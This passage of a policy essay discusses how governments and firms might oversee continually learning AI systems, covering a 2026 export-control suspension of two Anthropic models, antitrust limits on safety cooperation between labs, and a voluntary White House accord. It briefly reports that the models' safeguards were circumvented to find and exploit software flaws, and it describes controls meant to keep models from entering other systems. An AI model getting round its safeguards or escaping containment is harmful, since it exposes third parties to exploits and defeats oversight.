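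The pilot covers one condition and a few low-risk treatments. A physician can judge each decision quickly, and most mistakes would do limited harm. Many fields lack these advantages. A dangerous biological design, for example, might cause harm the first time someone used it. The pilot still shows that a regulator can apply a profession's existing standards to a narrow system without first deciding how to test AI in general.

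Specialised learners would suit governments that already divide regulation by field. Medical regulators could check medical systems and bank supervisors could check financial ones. If one field proved dangerous, its regulator could insist on slower updates without delaying the other fields. With a dominant learner, a medical regulator might reject a version that the bank supervisor had approved. The firm would then have to delay the update everywhere or keep an older version running in hospitals, which would turn its single learner into several.

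The agencies would also need to share their findings. If fifty specialised learners came from one base model, a fault that an agency found in one of them could also be present in the other forty-nine.

### One firm and one order

A government that wants to stop a dominant learner has to deal with only one firm, and its order can take effect quickly. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter about its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The letter required a licence before any foreign national could use them, even one who worked for Anthropic in the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* records that the letter arrived at 5:21 in the afternoon and gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone.

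According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the department reportedly acted because a US company had told senior officials that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards. This would let users find unknown software flaws and write programs to exploit them. On 26 June the department allowed certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5. *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026) reports that the department then lifted the controls. Anthropic restored worldwide access to Fable 5 on 1 July. According to Bove (2026), the Commerce Secretary said the government had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure that Fable was in "alignment" with American interests.

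The order worked because Anthropic obeyed it and controlled every copy. A government could not withdraw an open-weight model this way, because customers would already have downloaded it. With fifty specialised firms, the government might have to order each one separately, though if they all rented the same closed base model, one order to its provider could be enough.

The order was also blunt, and its legal basis was uncertain. The department relied on powers over emerging technologies and over exports that might help foreign military intelligence. Mayer Brown explains that the department had never treated a model itself as a controlled technology, and had said in earlier opinions that remote use of software was not an export. An American customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. S&P Global (2026) reported that a senior official later told Congress that other government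 agencies had not reviewed the order and were not legally required to.

In June, the government could remove two leading models for 19 days without stopping hospitals or banks, because customers could still use Anthropic's other models and those of its rivals. If a dominant learner ran those services, the same letter could do more harm than the fault it was meant to contain. Officials might therefore hesitate to send it, and the firm would know that. A government could preserve its power to act by requiring essential services to practise working without the system, or by ordering the firm to restore an earlier version instead of switching everything off.

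A market with several capable firms also gives officials more sources of information. Another company alerted them to the weakness in Anthropic's models. Firms may exaggerate a competitor's faults, but they have the skill to find them. Officials who supervised a dominant learner would depend much more on data from the firm running it, and might need that firm's help to understand the data. They would also find it harder to hire independent experts if nobody outside the firm had worked with a comparable system.

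The order to Anthropic was part of a wider policy. In *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, Lee (2026) reported in late June that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was also waiting for government approval. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the administration had reportedly completed a voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models by early August but declined to publish it. Nolan (2026) writes that critics warned a secret rulebook might let the government decide who got a head start. Small developers in particular objected, so supervision could itself push a market towards a few large firms.

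According to an October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, the executive order behind the framework called for government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. Thirty days is useful for a conventional model released a few times a year, but a learner updated weekly would go through about four more versions in that time. Reviewers would have to decide which changes count as a release, or inspect the learning process instead of its latest version.

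### Agreements between rivals

Developers could reduce the work of public evaluators by testing each other's systems and sharing what they find. OpenAI and Anthropic did this in 2025 with models they had already released. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists other possibilities, including reports of accidents and near misses, common technical standards, shared computing for safety tests, and agreements to pause if a model crosses a danger threshold. Developers of continual learners might also warn each other about harmful lessons their systems had learned, though these warnings could reveal what their customers were doing.

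Competition law makes some of this risky. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law on agreements between competitors, forbids agreements in restraint of trade. Courts treat a few kinds, such as fixing prices or dividing up a market, as illegal whatever the reason for them. They judge most others by the rule of reason, which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, thinks joint testing could survive this scrutiny, but a court might see a coordinated pause as a restriction of output, which the Act was meant to prevent.

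In September 2026, after Amodei called for a slower pace and the heads of rival companies endorsed the idea, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI. They claim that the companies made an illegal agreement that would reduce the value of paid subscriptions (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down by itself, but a developer that does so risks losing customers, and in Gan's model its rivals slow down much less than it does.

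Public endorsements may not amount to an agreement, but the companies were also in direct contact. OpenAI's head of global policy said in September that the company had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026).

AI companies then asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", an attempt to keep competitors out. The head of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law with the Justice Department, also doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more regulation and an exemption.

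Outside experts were also wary of an exemption. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) collected the views of competition specialists. Most opposed a special law, and many wanted the agencies to explain what existing law allows. One pointed to a long history of industries using safety as an excuse for standards that shut out competitors. Another thought courts should not weigh lost competition against safety at all, because that could lead them to weigh many other social aims too. The Chamber is a business lobby and chose the contributors, so their answers are more useful for their arguments than as a measure of the balance of opinion.

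Felstead suggests several ways to give firms more certainty. The Justice Department and the FTC could replace the guidelines on cooperation between competitors that they withdrew in December 2024. Developers could describe a specific plan to the Justice Department and ask for its view before they start. Congress could copy a 2015 law that lets companies share information about cyberattacks without breaching competition law. It could also amend a law that protects joint research. That law reduces the damages that research partners may have to pay, but it excludes agreements to restrict output. Felstead would allow such agreements only for demonstrated dangers, for a limited time and subject to review.

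Firms with specialised learners would face a different legal problem. A firm that sells litigation AI and one that sells chip design AI hardly compete, so they could share safety tests with less risk. But if they promised to stay out of each other's fields, they would be dividing up a market. A court would need to determine whether they had made such a promise or had ended up in separate niches because experience is expensive to repeat, as Sutskever expects. Regular safety meetings could make this harder to determine, since the firms could also use them to discuss dividing the market.

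Competition law would not prevent a dominant learner's owner from slowing down, because the firm would have no rival to make an agreement with. The firm could also set one standard for every field without negotiating with other firms. But it would be setting that standard for itself, and there would be no competitor with an interest in showing that the standard was too low.

### What the White House accord checks

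The companies' main joint commitment so far is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control.

| Layer | Task |
|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and keep them from entering other systems |
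| Internal checking team | Confirm that the controls work and that the company fixes problems |
| Independent outside auditor or evaluator | Assess whether the controls work |
| Independent committee of the board | Receive reports from the other three and make sure the company acts on them |

This design could suit continual learners fairly well. The controls cover models in use as well as in training, and the outside auditor judges the controls instead of certifying every version. As with the FDA's plans, more updates don't have to mean more outside checks. But the auditor would need to see how the firm decides what its system may learn, how it merges lessons from separate copies, and what it does when a test fails. This would be hard to judge from one visit a year if the process ran every night.

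The accord is voluntary. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding", that Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", and that laws may eventually follow. Gan notes that the accord sets no penalties and doesn't require companies to publish their audit results. A company could therefore continue after a bad audit, and its customers might never know.

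Companies also remain free to decide how fast they develop and how often they update, and Gan points out that each would still choose its own speed even if Congress turned the four layers into law. These choices affect how many versions inspectors have to check and how hard the companies race. The accord commits the companies to regular meetings on safety standards, but these could attract the same legal objections as their talks about slowing down. Gan thinks authorities could treat agreements on safety and the pace of research differently from agreements on prices, but doesn't claim that an exemption would be harmless.

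Most specialised firms are outside the accord. The six signatories supply many of the leading base models and most of the advanced AI chips, so good controls at those companies could prevent some faults from reaching specialists. The controls would not cover what a specialist's system later learned from its own customers. Not every important supplier signed, either. Cursor and Cognition built their coding models on the work of Moonshot, which is not a signatory, so the accord requires no outside audit of the base model or the specialised versions.
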